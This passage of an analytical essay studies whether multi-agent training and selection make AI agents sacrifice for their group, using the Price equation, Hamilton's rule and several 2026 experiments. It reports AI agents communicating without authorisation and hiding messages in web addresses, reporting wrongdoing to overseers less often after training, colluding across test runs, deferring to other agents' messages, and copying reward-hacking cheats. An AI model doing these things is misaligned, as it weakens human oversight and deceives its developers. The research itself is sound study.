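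The benefit of some self-interest seems to come from the need to divide labour. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an agent only chooses between cooperating and defecting, full sharing led to full cooperation. In the same game, Radke and colleagues (2022) put 30 agents into teams and paired them at random, with a cost of cooperation c and a benefit b. They show that cooperating is in an agent's interest only if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c), which is one in three for c = 1 and b = 5. With five teams of six, the chance was only one in five, yet the agents learned to cooperate with everyone, including outsiders. When the benefit was only 2, they cooperated with teammates and defected against outsiders. So group reward can make agents cooperate with outsiders more than their incentives warrant when the benefit is large relative to the cost. However, these teams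 were not competing for anything, as rival deployers are.

Other methods keep each agent's reward separate but adjust it. Inequity aversion lowers an agent's reward when it earns more or less than others, using two coefficients that the designer has to tune. Altmann and colleagues found that it failed to produce cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma. In their method, DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. They reply with the difference between their own average reward and the reported one, and both sides adjust their rewards by that difference.

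A prisoner who testifies alone goes free, and its partner gets three years. If each prisoner's average equals its latest payoff, DRIVE swaps these two payoffs. The one who testified then counts three years against itself, which is worse than the one year it would get if both stayed silent. The silent partner counts none, which is better than the two years it would get if both testified. Silence is therefore the better choice whatever the other prisoner does.

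These methods all depend on designers who control the rewards on both sides. A deployer's agents can exchange reward differences, but a rival has no reason to let its agents take part or to report honestly. Altmann and colleagues note that methods in which one learner tries to influence what another learns often need access to the other's weights. A competitor would not grant that access. Group reward can therefore teach agents to sacrifice within one developer's training, but agents from different developers need some other reason to help each other.

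### A company of language models with one reward

*Avalon-M1* describes training a language model this way on a larger scale. Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, had one agent act as chief executive and hire up to eight specialists, all copies of a model with 120 billion parameters. The agents shared files and a message board. The reward for a run was the total its members earned, and every word any member produced got the same credit. The algorithm compared 16 attempts at a time. About four fifths of the attempts involved groups, and the rest a single agent.

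After 200 training steps, the groups' average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. The agents also thought more about their colleagues and offered more help. Zarov and colleagues then had versions of the model from various points in training play a series of games that they had not been rewarded for.

In a public goods game, contributions peaked at step 100, collapsed by step 150 and only partly recovered by step 200. When agents could punish free riders, contributions stayed close to the maximum throughout. In another game, eight agents each chose between a safe 4 tokens and a share in a hunt that succeeded only if at least six joined. The share that joined fell steadily after step 100. The agents wrote that they could not rely on enough others to take part, and did not give selfish reasons. In a game between two teams, the share of tokens spent on harming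 the other team fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2%, then climbed back to 10–12%. The agents kept much of what they saved for themselves, and never put more than 1% into a pool that would have benefited both teams.

The game closest to sacrifice had a crew of eight with limited breathing gas, and two had to leave and die for the other six to survive. Some agents volunteered at every stage of training. Training at first reduced unnecessary deaths, from an average of 0.73 per run at step 50 to between 0.03 and 0.30 from step 150 onward, and the average number of survivors rose from 5.23 to a peak of 5.60. The first disasters came at step 200. In 2 of 30 runs the crew drew lots, most of those drawn refused to go, nobody else offered, and the gas ran out with six or seven still aboard. One agent that had been drawn wrote, "I'm not volunteering to go through the moon pool", the exit in the floor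 of the station.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model's cooperation became more conditional under group reward, holding up where someone enforced it or where it brought a benefit within the episode, and declining where it depended on trust. Group reward thus did not make the model steadily more generous. The training tasks may explain this. The members of a company all worked on one job, and helping with it seldom meant choosing between one's own task and someone else's. The model could earn the whole reward by learning to coordinate, without learning to accept a loss.

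The evidence is limited, partly because Zarov and colleagues had much less computing power than the leading laboratories. They also did not train the same model alone on the same tasks for comparison, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have changed its behaviour in the games in the same way. The games put no real task at risk, so an agent that "dies" in one gives up nothing that its training had taught it to want.

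### Hazards of each kind of training

The same model became less likely to tell humans about wrongdoing. In one scenario, where a group of agents could take control from a human committee, every run at step 50 produced at least one report to an independent inspector. From step 100 onward, at most 7% of runs produced a report or a petition to the committee. In a scenario modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the people in charge of the evaluation fell from 77% to zero. The agents still refused to take part in the harm. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training had never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the group, but they did not test this.

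Anderson (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) expects different rewards to cause different problems. Fully cooperative training may make agents too ready to drop their own task for one the group assigns, which makes large-scale collusion easier. It also favours terse messages between agents, which humans may find hard to read. If developers instead reward each agent for its apparent share of the result, agents gain by claiming credit, free-riding and hiding their work so that nobody can copy it. Competitive training favours exploitation, as when Claude models trained to resist hostile agents became dishonest sellers in a simulated market.

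The second of these problems matters for sacrifice because rewarding individual contributions is the usual answer to free riding. Under a rule that rewards visible contributions, an agent gets nothing for a contribution that is hard to see, such as trying a method and finding that it fails. Anderson adds that having another model watch for bad behaviour will not solve the problem as long as the behaviour earns reward, because agents then learn to do it less conspicuously.

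### Three explanations of the July 2026 agents

OpenAI traces the agents' unauthorised communication to training with its collaboration tool, which lets a model delegate work to subagents. The agents learned that working together was useful, and in rare cases they kept doing it on tasks where the tool was switched off. An agent would leave a note in shared storage, perhaps as a memory aid, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. In May 2026, one agent that needed a missing file left the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI also gives an invented but typical example, in which an agent hides a message in a web address, offering the answer to question 12 and asking for the answer to question 19.

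OpenAI found that training then reinforced such behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. This explains well why the July agents looked for each other and built a message board. Swapping answers raises both agents' scores, so rewarding each agent for its own score is enough to reinforce it. It does not explain why some agents gave up their own runs.

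A second explanation is group reward. If OpenAI trained groups of agents that each submitted their own answer, and rewarded each one for the group's total score, the agents would have learned to fail when that helped enough others pass, and would have kept doing so in a test that scored each agent alone. This fits agent 49903, which weighed the possible benefit of its after-the-run report against the risk to its own submission. It also fits what Cotra said in an interview, that some agents which had solved their tasks honestly went on to help the others. But OpenAI has described only training in which several agents work on the same task. A subagent that submits no answer has no score to give up, so this training would not directly teach an agent to sacrifice its score.

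This training could, however, teach obedience, which is the third explanation. A subagent that shares in the reward for the orchestrator's result does well by carrying out its part, even if it doesn't know how that part helps. Following whatever instructions it finds would be a good enough rule. Ants similarly follow scent trails without any notion of the colony's interest, and parasites exploit them by imitating the signals. An agent with this habit might treat a stranger's message on a board like an order from an orchestrator. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training was important in making the agents defer to one another. The recruiters, the explicit signals to go ahead and KAM1196A's talk of obeying the group all fit this explanation.

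| Explanation | What training rewarded | When an agent should give up its score |
|---|---|---|
| Habits from the collaboration tool | Working together through the tool | Seldom, though it should share and trade wherever it finds a channel |
| Group reward | The summed results of agents with separate tasks | When the others stand to gain more than it loses, whether or not anyone asks |
| Learned obedience | The orchestrator's result | When a message tells it to, even if the group gains little |

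The explanations can all be partly true, and the transcripts seem to support more than one. EARLY[big] gave in after others pressed it, which looks like obedience, but it also calculated that its own prospects were close to zero. An experiment could separate these explanations. A model with a solvable task would read a board on which other agents either mention that a risky test would help them or order the model to run it, and the experimenters would vary how much the test helps. A model trained with group reward should be more likely to run the test when the benefit is larger, while an obedient model should run it when ordered to, even if the benefit is trivial.

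Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs through public code repositories. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, and would find this less worrying than if models learned to coordinate as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, contrasts older and newer models. In a study of OpenAI's o3 and some experimental models, which almost certainly had no multi-agent training, treating the models as reward-seekers predicted their behaviour well. The agents in the July incident, whose models presumably did have such training, sometimes did not act as if they sought reward only for their own episode.

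### What happens when the model later trains alone

A model that has learned to sacrifice under group reward may go on to train on tasks it does alone. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a way to think about what happens to the habit. They show that a training step changes the average level T of any trait in a model's outputs by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the step changes that output's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait. (A second term drops out when the trait depends only on the text of the output.) A trait spreads if the outputs that show it are also the ones that become more likely, whether or not the reward had anything to do with the trait.

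For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the equation becomes x(1 − x)(ω₁ − ω₀). Here x is the share of outputs with the trait, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for outputs with and without it. If ω₁ − ω₀ is the same, a trait present in half of all outputs changes about 25 times as fast as one present in 1%. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, similarly describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting mix of strategies influences where training ends up. A rare habit of helping could therefore survive a lot of training against it, while a common one would decline faster at first.

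Solo training can work against helping only if there is someone to help. If the agent is alone, helpers and non-helpers earn the same, ω₁ equals ω₀, and the habit stays as common as it was. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this pattern in real training. Before reinforcement learning began, the model's developers measured how common various behaviours were and whether the reward favoured them. Favoured behaviours became more common, disfavoured ones became less common, and neutral ones stayed at their initial level. Tests of the reward side of this model of training, across 318 training runs, gave a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. A sacrifice habit that no solo task brings out could therefore remain in a deployed model without showing up in its solo scores.

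If solo tasks offer a way to reach other agents, as some of OpenAI's did by accident, agents that give up reward to help others score lower than the rest, so training weakens the habit of helping. But training can strengthen the habit if it occurs alongside behavior that earns reward. Agents that read the board found useful answers there, and if the same agents were also the ones inclined to help, rewarding the reading would have strengthened both habits.

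Soubki and colleagues found a similar effect with deference. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestion was right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests. If messages from other agents were usually useful in training, a model could learn to obey them in the same way, without any group reward.

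Variety in training may also matter. *Physics of RL*, an online essay with a simple mathematical model, argues that the more diverse the training tasks, the more likely a model is to learn to reason about reward itself instead of relying on habits that happen to earn it. A habit of helping earns reward only in tasks with group reward, while working out what the grader counts helps earn it in every task. A model that reasons about reward would help when it believed the group's result counted and stop when it believed only its own did. Its sacrifices would then last only as long as its developer or deployer kept rewarding the group, and it would notice the change without further training.

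## Selection within and between groups, and groups made of copies

Deployers decide which models to run next and how many copies of each, and these decisions can make a habit of self-sacrifice more or less common even without further training. Selection within groups works against the habit, selection between groups favours it, and the Price equation shows which effect is stronger.

### The Price equation

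George Price, an American who had worked as a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory, derived the equation in London around 1970. For a population divided into groups it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is the share of contributors in a group, and Δz̄ is the change in the share of contributors in the whole population from one round to the next. A group's fitness, w, is the number of successors its members leave, divided by the average for all groups. For AI agents, a successor is an agent of the same kind that runs in the next round.

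Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and contributor share, measures between-group selection. It is positive if groups with more contributors leave more successors. E(wΔz) is the average change in contributor share within groups, weighted by group fitness. *The Price Equation Program* explains that this term measures within-group selection. It dropped out when Soubki and colleagues applied the equation to training.

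The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, as Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear*. It therefore predicts nothing until each member's fitness is specified. Suppose ten agents play the public goods game in two groups of five, half of the ten contribute, and each agent's fitness is 1 plus its score. Adding 1 keeps fitness above zero for a lone contributor, which scores −0.4. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* makes a similar assumption for people, who move to groups with higher payoffs, so that each group grows in proportion to its average payoff.

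For example, one group might have four contributors and one free rider, and another might have one contributor and four free riders. In the first group, each contributor has a fitness of 2.4 and the free rider has 3.4, for a total of 13 successors. The contributors produce 9.6 of them, so their share of the group falls from 80% to 74%. In the second group, the contributor has a fitness of 0.6 and each free rider has 1.6, for a total of 7 successors, so the contributor's share falls from 20% to 9%.

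Contributors' share falls within each group, but their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 51% (9.6 + 0.6 = 10.2 of the 20 successors). This happens because the group where they are common leaves almost twice as many successors as the other.

The equation's two terms nearly cancel. The groups' relative fitness is 1.3 and 0.7, each 0.3 from the average of 1, and their contributor shares are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 from the average of 0.5. The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In each group, the change in the contributor share times the group's relative fitness is −0.08, so the second term is −0.08 and the sum is +0.01.

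Other ways of dividing the same ten agents give very different results.

| Contributors in the two groups | Between-group term | Within-group term | Contributors in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 75% |
| 4 and 1 | +0.09 | −0.08 | 51% |
| 3 and 2 | +0.01 | −0.12 | 39% |

In all three cases five agents contribute and the average score is 1 point, so only the grouping differs. In this game, contributors become more common if differences between groups make up more than c/b, or one third, of the trait's variance. The variance across the ten agents is 0.25. When the split is four and one, differences between the groups account for 0.09 of that, or 36%, so contributors become more common. They become less common when the split is three and two, which gives 4%, and when a large population is sorted into groups of five at random, which gives about 20%.

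Even the four-and-one split helps contributors only for a while. If the two groups keep growing separately on the same terms, the contributors' share of the population goes from 51% to 53%, back to 51% and then to 43%, as free riders take over the first group. Contributors can last only if something keeps sorting them into groups of their own.

A deployer can also remove within-group selection by copying whole teams instead of only their best members. If every member of a group leaves the same number of successors, the share of contributors rises to 59% with the four-and-one split and to 51% even with the three-and-two split.

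### Hamilton's rule and relatedness

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a simpler condition in 1964. Selection favours a costly act of help if

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the receiver and r their relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, and for identical twins it is 1. Relatedness need not come from family ties.

For a trait that an agent either has or lacks, relatedness is the probability that a contributor's groupmate is a contributor minus the probability that a free rider's groupmate is one. When contributors are split four and one between two groups, these probabilities are 60% and 40%, so relatedness is 0.2. An agent that contributes in the public goods game loses 0.4 and gives the other four members 2.4 between them, so relatedness must exceed 0.4/2.4, or one sixth, for selection to favor contributing. The four-and-one split is just above that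 threshold. With a split of five and none, relatedness is 1. With three and two, it is −0.2, because contributors have fewer contributing groupmates on average than free riders do.

Biologists have long disagreed about whether kin selection, in which sacrifice spreads because it helps relatives, is the same thing as group selection. Gardner thinks the Price equation has largely settled the matter. Both methods start from the same covariance between trait and fitness across the whole population. Kin selection divides it into the effect of an individual's trait on itself and the effect of its partners' traits on it, while group selection divides it into differences between groups and differences within them. The four-and-one split supports this, because the kin version, (0.2 × 2.4 − 0.4) × 0.25/2, again gives +0.01. Here 0.25 is the variance and 2 is the average fitness.

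The economist van Veelen (2020) disagrees in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*. He holds that some group selection is not kin selection, and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of change wrong. Much of this disagreement depends on what b and c stand for. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, van Veelen and like-minded critics treat them as payoffs, while those who generalise the rule treat them as coefficients of a statistical regression. The payoff version can fail if the benefits of several acts of help do not simply add up.

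Information often needs to be found only once, so repeating the work adds nothing. Suppose one risky test is enough, as in some of the July 2026 experiments, and the first run gives a group of five agents 3 points to share equally. In one group all five agents run the test, and in another nobody does. Each agent starts with a fitness of 1. Those in the first group give up 1 and get back 0.6, which leaves them at 0.6, while those in the second group stay at 1. Contributors fall from 50% of the population to 37.5%. Yet relatedness is 1, and a single test easily satisfies Hamilton's rule, since the other four agents gain 2.4 in total and the one running it loses a net 0.4.

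The regression version of Hamilton's rule would get the direction right. But Allen notes in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025) that this is only because whoever applies it already knows how the population changed. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), van Veelen derives a family of rules with extra terms for non-additive effects. The plain rule is the special case for additive benefits. *The inclusive fitness controversy* suggests keeping kin selection, a process in nature, separate from the methods for analysing it. The disagreement is mostly about those methods, and neither side disputes the head counts in the examples above.

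### The argument from copies

Groups of AI agents look like the best case for sacrifice, because a deployer can fill a group with copies of one model. The argument goes like this:

1. All members of the group run on the same weights.
2. Agents with the same weights behave alike.
3. So no free rider can arise inside the group.
4. So only whole groups compete, and groups whose members sacrifice for one another win.

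If all this holds, the within-group term is zero and relatedness is 1, as in the five-and-none case. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, supports the last step mathematically. He shows that groups will look designed to maximise their own success only if something, such as clonality, nearly eliminates selection within them.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) makes a similar argument about simulated human brains. Their owners could save an emulation in its most productive state, start a fresh copy for every short task and delete it afterwards. Self-concerned emulations would resist deletion, but emulations that cared about their group's shared aims would accept it, and their group would get much more work out of the same computers. Competition would push wages down to the cost of running an emulation, at which point even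 a modest productivity advantage would let the self-sacrificing groups outbid everyone else for computing power.

The economist Robin Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias. He argues that shared values are only one of many things that help a group coordinate, and that copies could get most of the gains through contracts, property rights and trade. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to end when it can no longer cover its costs. He adds that evolution and human organisations enforce strong loyalty on small scales but much less on large ones.

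Language models already resemble Shulman's emulations in that an agent can end its own run without reducing the number of copies its deployer can start later. An animal that dies for its group, by contrast, leaves no more offspring.

### Teams that mix models

The first step fails whenever a group contains more than one model, as Anthropic's research assistant does and the July 2026 group did.

Self-sacrifice can survive more mixing of models within teams when the agent making the sacrifice gives up less. Suppose some models contribute in the public goods game and others free ride. If a deployer fills each place in a team at random, a contributor is no more likely than a free rider to have contributing teammates, and relatedness is zero. If a deployer uses one model for the whole team, relatedness is 1. When there are deployers of both kinds, relatedness equals the share of deployers that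 use one model per team, and contributors spread if that share is more than one in six. This low threshold assumes that a contributor gets back 0.6 of every point it gives.

An experiment with bacteria gives an idea of how demanding the conditions for total sacrifice are. In *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025) used two engineered strains of *E. coli*. Cells of the first strain burst when they meet an antibiotic and release an enzyme that breaks it down. Cells of the second strain, the cheaters, release nothing. Groups of only cheaters hardly grow. In groups of only self-sacrificing cells, a few cells survive and regrow once their dead relatives have cleared enough of the antibiotic. In mixed groups, the cheaters recover first and take over.

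The researchers mixed the strains in equal numbers and used a robotic laboratory to spread them over hundreds of tiny wells, with an average of one or two cells in each. The cells grew, were exposed to the antibiotic and were then pooled again. The self-sacrificing strain became more common if wells started with fewer than about 1.5 cells on average, and less common if they started with more. At two cells per well it could still spread, but only under a stronger dose, which hurt the cheaters in mixed wells. Since a single cheater spoils a group, this kind of sacrifice needs groups that almost always consist entirely of helpers. If half of all AI models free ride and a deployer picks five at random, only about one team in 32 will have no free riders.

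Mixed teams also make it harder to tell which model deserves to spread. An orchestrator and a subagent have different jobs, and one may score higher because its job is easier. Gardner's 2015 paper deals with the same problem in insect colonies, where a gene can become more common just because it happened to occur in well-placed individuals. He compares individuals only with others of the same class, then adds up the results, weighting each class by its long-term importance. A deployer who compares free-riding orchestrators with helpful subagents may credit free-riding for a higher score that comes from the orchestrator's job.

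### One trained agent among four teammates

Even if every member of a group began as the same model, fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) can make one differ from the rest. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much one such member can influence the others. They call the effect Alignment Propagation.

Two teams of five play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Before each round, the members of each team speak in turn and then vote, and the majority decides whether the team cooperates or defects. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count for three, five and ten times as much, respectively, to make betrayal more tempting.

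To make the trained agent, which they call a seed, the researchers had the larger model Kimi-K2 play 10,000 games and argue for cooperation. They discarded the cases in which it reasoned about retaliation and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on those in which it cooperated on principle. They then tested teams on scenarios the seed had not seen in training. A team of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, a team of one seed and four untrained agents in 62.2%, and a team of five seeds in 95.6%.

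Most of the increase came from what the seed said. When the researchers let it announce its vote but give no reasons, cooperation reached only 38%. Its vote alone helps because the team then needs two more votes for a majority instead of three. But an agent fine-tuned on general reasoning, with no examples of cooperation, also took the team to 41%, so some of the effect of a single seed may not come from its special training. The effect also varied by scenario. In another set of runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a scenario about computer chips but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war.

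Seeds could influence agents running on a different model. One Qwen seed raised cooperation among LLaMA agents from about 65% to 92%, though Mistral agents were harder to influence. A seed trained to argue for defection lowered cooperation among LLaMA agents from 62% to 13%.

In this game, "cooperation" means a team's decision to be generous to its rival. The vote binds all five members and they share the result, so no member can free ride on its teammates. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether individual sacrifice would last in a group with a free rider. It does provide evidence against the idea that a group's weights determine its behaviour, because four unmodified agents behaved very differently depending on which agent was the fifth.

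Hsing and colleagues also ran a public goods game in which each member chose its own contribution. Untrained agents contributed an average of 58.5 without a seed, 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four. The rise is much smaller than in the voting game, perhaps because no member's choice binds the others. Hsing and colleagues do not report adding the seed that argues for defection to this game, which would directly test internal stability.

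Some of the seeds' influence remained after they were removed. When the researchers replaced a single seed with an untrained agent after its team had settled into cooperation, cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3%, still far above the level in teams that never had a seed. But the remaining agents could see the outcome of the previous round, so they may have been responding to a good result rather than to an argument they had accepted.

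How agents communicate also affects how far some of them can influence the rest. In a simulation of 100 agents that traded in pairs, trade among untrained agents barely increased until trained altruists made up half the population. In a team where everyone hears every speech, one persuader reaches all the others at once. A large group with a message board works more like such a team.

### Copies that act differently

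Members can also come to behave differently even if nobody changes their weights. In Anthropic's experiment, 12 of the 30 copies did not choose the most common branch name. In the lake experiment, the last sentence of the prompt largely determined whether agents volunteered to be removed. A team whose members have different prompts can therefore contain both helpers and free riders.

Whether this matters depends on what selection acts on. When deployers choose between models, selection acts on differences in weights, and relatedness within a group of copies is 1. A copy that free rides because of something in its context does not pass on the free riding, since the next agent starts from the same weights with an empty context. But training that rewards each agent for its own score acts on differences between runs, and by that measure copies that decide independently have a relatedness of zero.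 The second step of the argument from copies therefore holds for what copies tend to do, but not for what each one does in a given run.

Agents can also imitate each other during a run, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads from agent to agent. The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

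Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds and gave them a shared file of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it did not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

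In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, although the file was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Team members who saw an empty file but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68 cases.

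Rejecting cheats only partly protected the teams. When an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. One warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents while the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% cheated despite the warning once the cheat was labeled "accepted".

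Cheating differs from free riding because a cheat takes nothing from its teammates and even leaves them a working method, so Vaid's teams were still sharing. But cheating spread in the experiment much as free riding could. An agent that kept the rule lost its pass, saw that a rule-breaking copy had succeeded, and broke the rule too. A contributor that sees a free rider outscore it is in a similar position, and if the others follow one by one, the whole group can stop contributing within a single run.

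There are two reasons to expect free riding to spread less easily than this. Seeing an accepted cheat gave agents a method they might not have found themselves, whereas an agent needs no example to learn how to do nothing. The cheaters also had a visible label that showed the system had approved their work, and a group that never publishes individual scores gives its members less to imitate. But seeing teammates fail seems to make agents more likely to cheat even without an example of cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those given an empty file. Helpers that keep seeing other helpers fail might likewise stop helping.

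The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Copying the weights therefore does not guarantee that a group is internally stable. Its stability may depend on how firmly the model holds to a behaviour and on how much the copies can see of each other's success.

### Starting again from the same weights

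Shulman foresaw that copies would drift apart as they had different experiences. He proposed deleting each one after a short time and replacing it with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Deployers do this whenever they start a new agent with an empty context. Vaid's results suggest that it works. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted then got a new problem with an empty file. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated.

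A bad habit that spreads inside a group can end with the run, and a group of helpers that collapses can start the next run as helpers again. This protection is limited because agents now run for days, as many of those in the July incident did, and a whole group can collapse in that time. Notes and shared files also carry habits into later runs to some degree. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would permanently change later agents if it entered a lasting shared memory or the data for the next round of training.

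Frequent restarts also have a drawback, which Hanson raised against Shulman. Copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A deployer who always starts from the same state keeps the copies alike but discards their experience, while one who keeps the experienced copies gets more skilled agents that grow less and less alike.

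### When rivals run the same model

Even if all members of every group behave alike, sacrifice spreads only if the groups differ from one another. In the Price equation, two groups of five contributors have the same average level of sacrifice, z, so the covariance is zero and nothing changes. Many competing deployers rent the same few models, and when both sides of a contest run copies of one model, the outcome cannot make that model's habits more or less common. Identical weights protect sacrifice from free riders inside a group, but when competing groups share those weights, there is also no selection in favour of sacrifice.

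Such rivals still differ in their prompts and software. Deployers keep the prompts that work and copy them from one another, so a prompt can be inherited much as a gene is. If one sentence can make agents volunteer for their own removal, competition between deployers could favour sentences that encourage sacrifice, while the weights stay the same.

Where rivals do use different models, selection may still not work as it does among animals. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will make AI systems selfish. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development to breeding domestic animals. People pick the traits they want, such as docility, and can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small random changes. The same objection applies to the argument that selection among groups of copies will produce sacrifice,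 because that argument also relies on blind selection.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that developers share improvements across lineages, which weakens natural selection because a successful trait no longer stays in one line of descent. If agents that sacrificed for one another won customers for one company, its competitors could train their next models to do the same. Self-sacrifice would then spread faster than it would through winning contests alone, but it would no longer give one group an advantage over another.

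## Conflict between groups: models and experiments

In the examples so far, groups with more contributors left more successors without any contact between groups. But groups can also attack each other, and Darwin thought that war might foster solidarity within a group. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models this idea in a simulation of prehistoric foragers, in which sacrifice for one's own group survives only alongside hostility to other groups.

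### How the model works

Each person in the model is either an altruist or not, and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists give up some of their own payoff to benefit everyone in their group, and parochial people are hostile to other groups. Only parochial altruists fight, because fighting requires both hostility to the other group and willingness to risk death for one's own.

Altruism and parochialism both reduce a person's own payoff. An altruist contributes 0.01 to a public good that produces 0.02, shared among the group's 26 people, so the altruist gets back only about 8% of the contribution, compared with 60% in the five-agent game. Parochial people miss out on trade. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person earns 0.001 for every tolerant person in the other group, or up to 0.026, which is more than twice what an altruist contributes.

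Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) lists the steps. The simulation starts with 20 groups of 26 adults, all of them tolerant non-altruists, and repeats the following for 50,000 generations:

1. Each group meets another. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant people in one group times the share in the other. All other meetings are hostile.
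2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to Δ, the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters.
3. The group with more fighters wins with probability ½ + ½Δ. Otherwise the war ends in a draw.
4. Each fighter on either side dies with a probability of 14%. If there is a winner, each surviving member of the losing group then dies with probability 2.5Δ.
5. Children of randomly chosen couples in the winning group take the places of the dead.
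6. Each group plays the public goods game, and couples have children in proportion to their earnings. A child inherits each trait from either parent at random, with a small chance of mutation.
7. A quarter of each group moves to other groups.

Suppose two groups have 26 members each. One has 13 fighters, the other has 5, and everyone else is a tolerant non-altruist. The groups meet peacefully 40% of the time (13/26 × 21/26). Because Δ is 8/26, 31% of hostile meetings lead to war, so the groups go to war in 18% of all meetings. The stronger group wins 65% of these wars. When it wins, it loses about two fighters, the weaker group loses about 20 members, and the winners' children fill the empty places. Together the groups have 18 fighters before the war and 19 to 20 afterwards, although the war kills about six fighters. In a draw, fighters die on both sides and neither group gains anything.

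Some of the assumptions in Choi and Bowles's model work against altruism. Groups have a fixed size, so a group of altruists cannot outgrow the others in peacetime. People also mate at random within their group, and a fighter and a tolerant non-altruist have children of all four types in equal numbers, so inheritance does not link the two traits.

### Two stable states

Neither altruism nor parochialism survives without the other. Parochial people lose trade, and without altruists they win no wars to make up for it. Altruists lose to non-altruists in their own group, and they can't make up for that through war unless there are parochial people to start one.

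Together the traits can spread, and the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruists, about 15% are parochial, and only 4% are both. In the warlike state, both traits reach about 85%, on average two thirds of the population are parochial altruists, and 3.6% of the population die in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for early humans, based on archaeology and ethnography, that is more than three times as high, so their result does not depend on an implausible amount of killing.

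The population can jump from either state to the other, usually after a run of chance events. A jump to the warlike state can take fewer than 200 generations (about 5,000 years). Wars are most frequent when 40 to 70% of people are parochial altruists, because groups then differ most in strength. When nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, groups are more evenly matched and go to war less often.

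Fighters gain from war because they mostly face groups with fewer fighters. When a fighter helps its group win, the children who replace the losers come from a group with many fighters, so its sacrifice mainly benefits others like itself. In the Price equation, war strengthens selection between groups enough to outweigh selection within them.

Larger groups and more migration both weaken the effect because they make groups more alike. Migration mixes the groups, and chance makes less difference to the makeup of a large group. If half of a population are fighters and people form groups at random, the share of fighters typically deviates from a half by about 10 percentage points in groups of 26, but by only 5 in groups of 100. When groups differ less, they fight fewer wars, and those wars are less lopsided.

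### Objections to the model

Choi and Bowles presented their model as an account of how human genes might have evolved. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now find this implausible because of the assumptions needed to fit the model to prehistory. Böhm and colleagues think a "cultural" interpretation is still open, in which the model describes how people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations.

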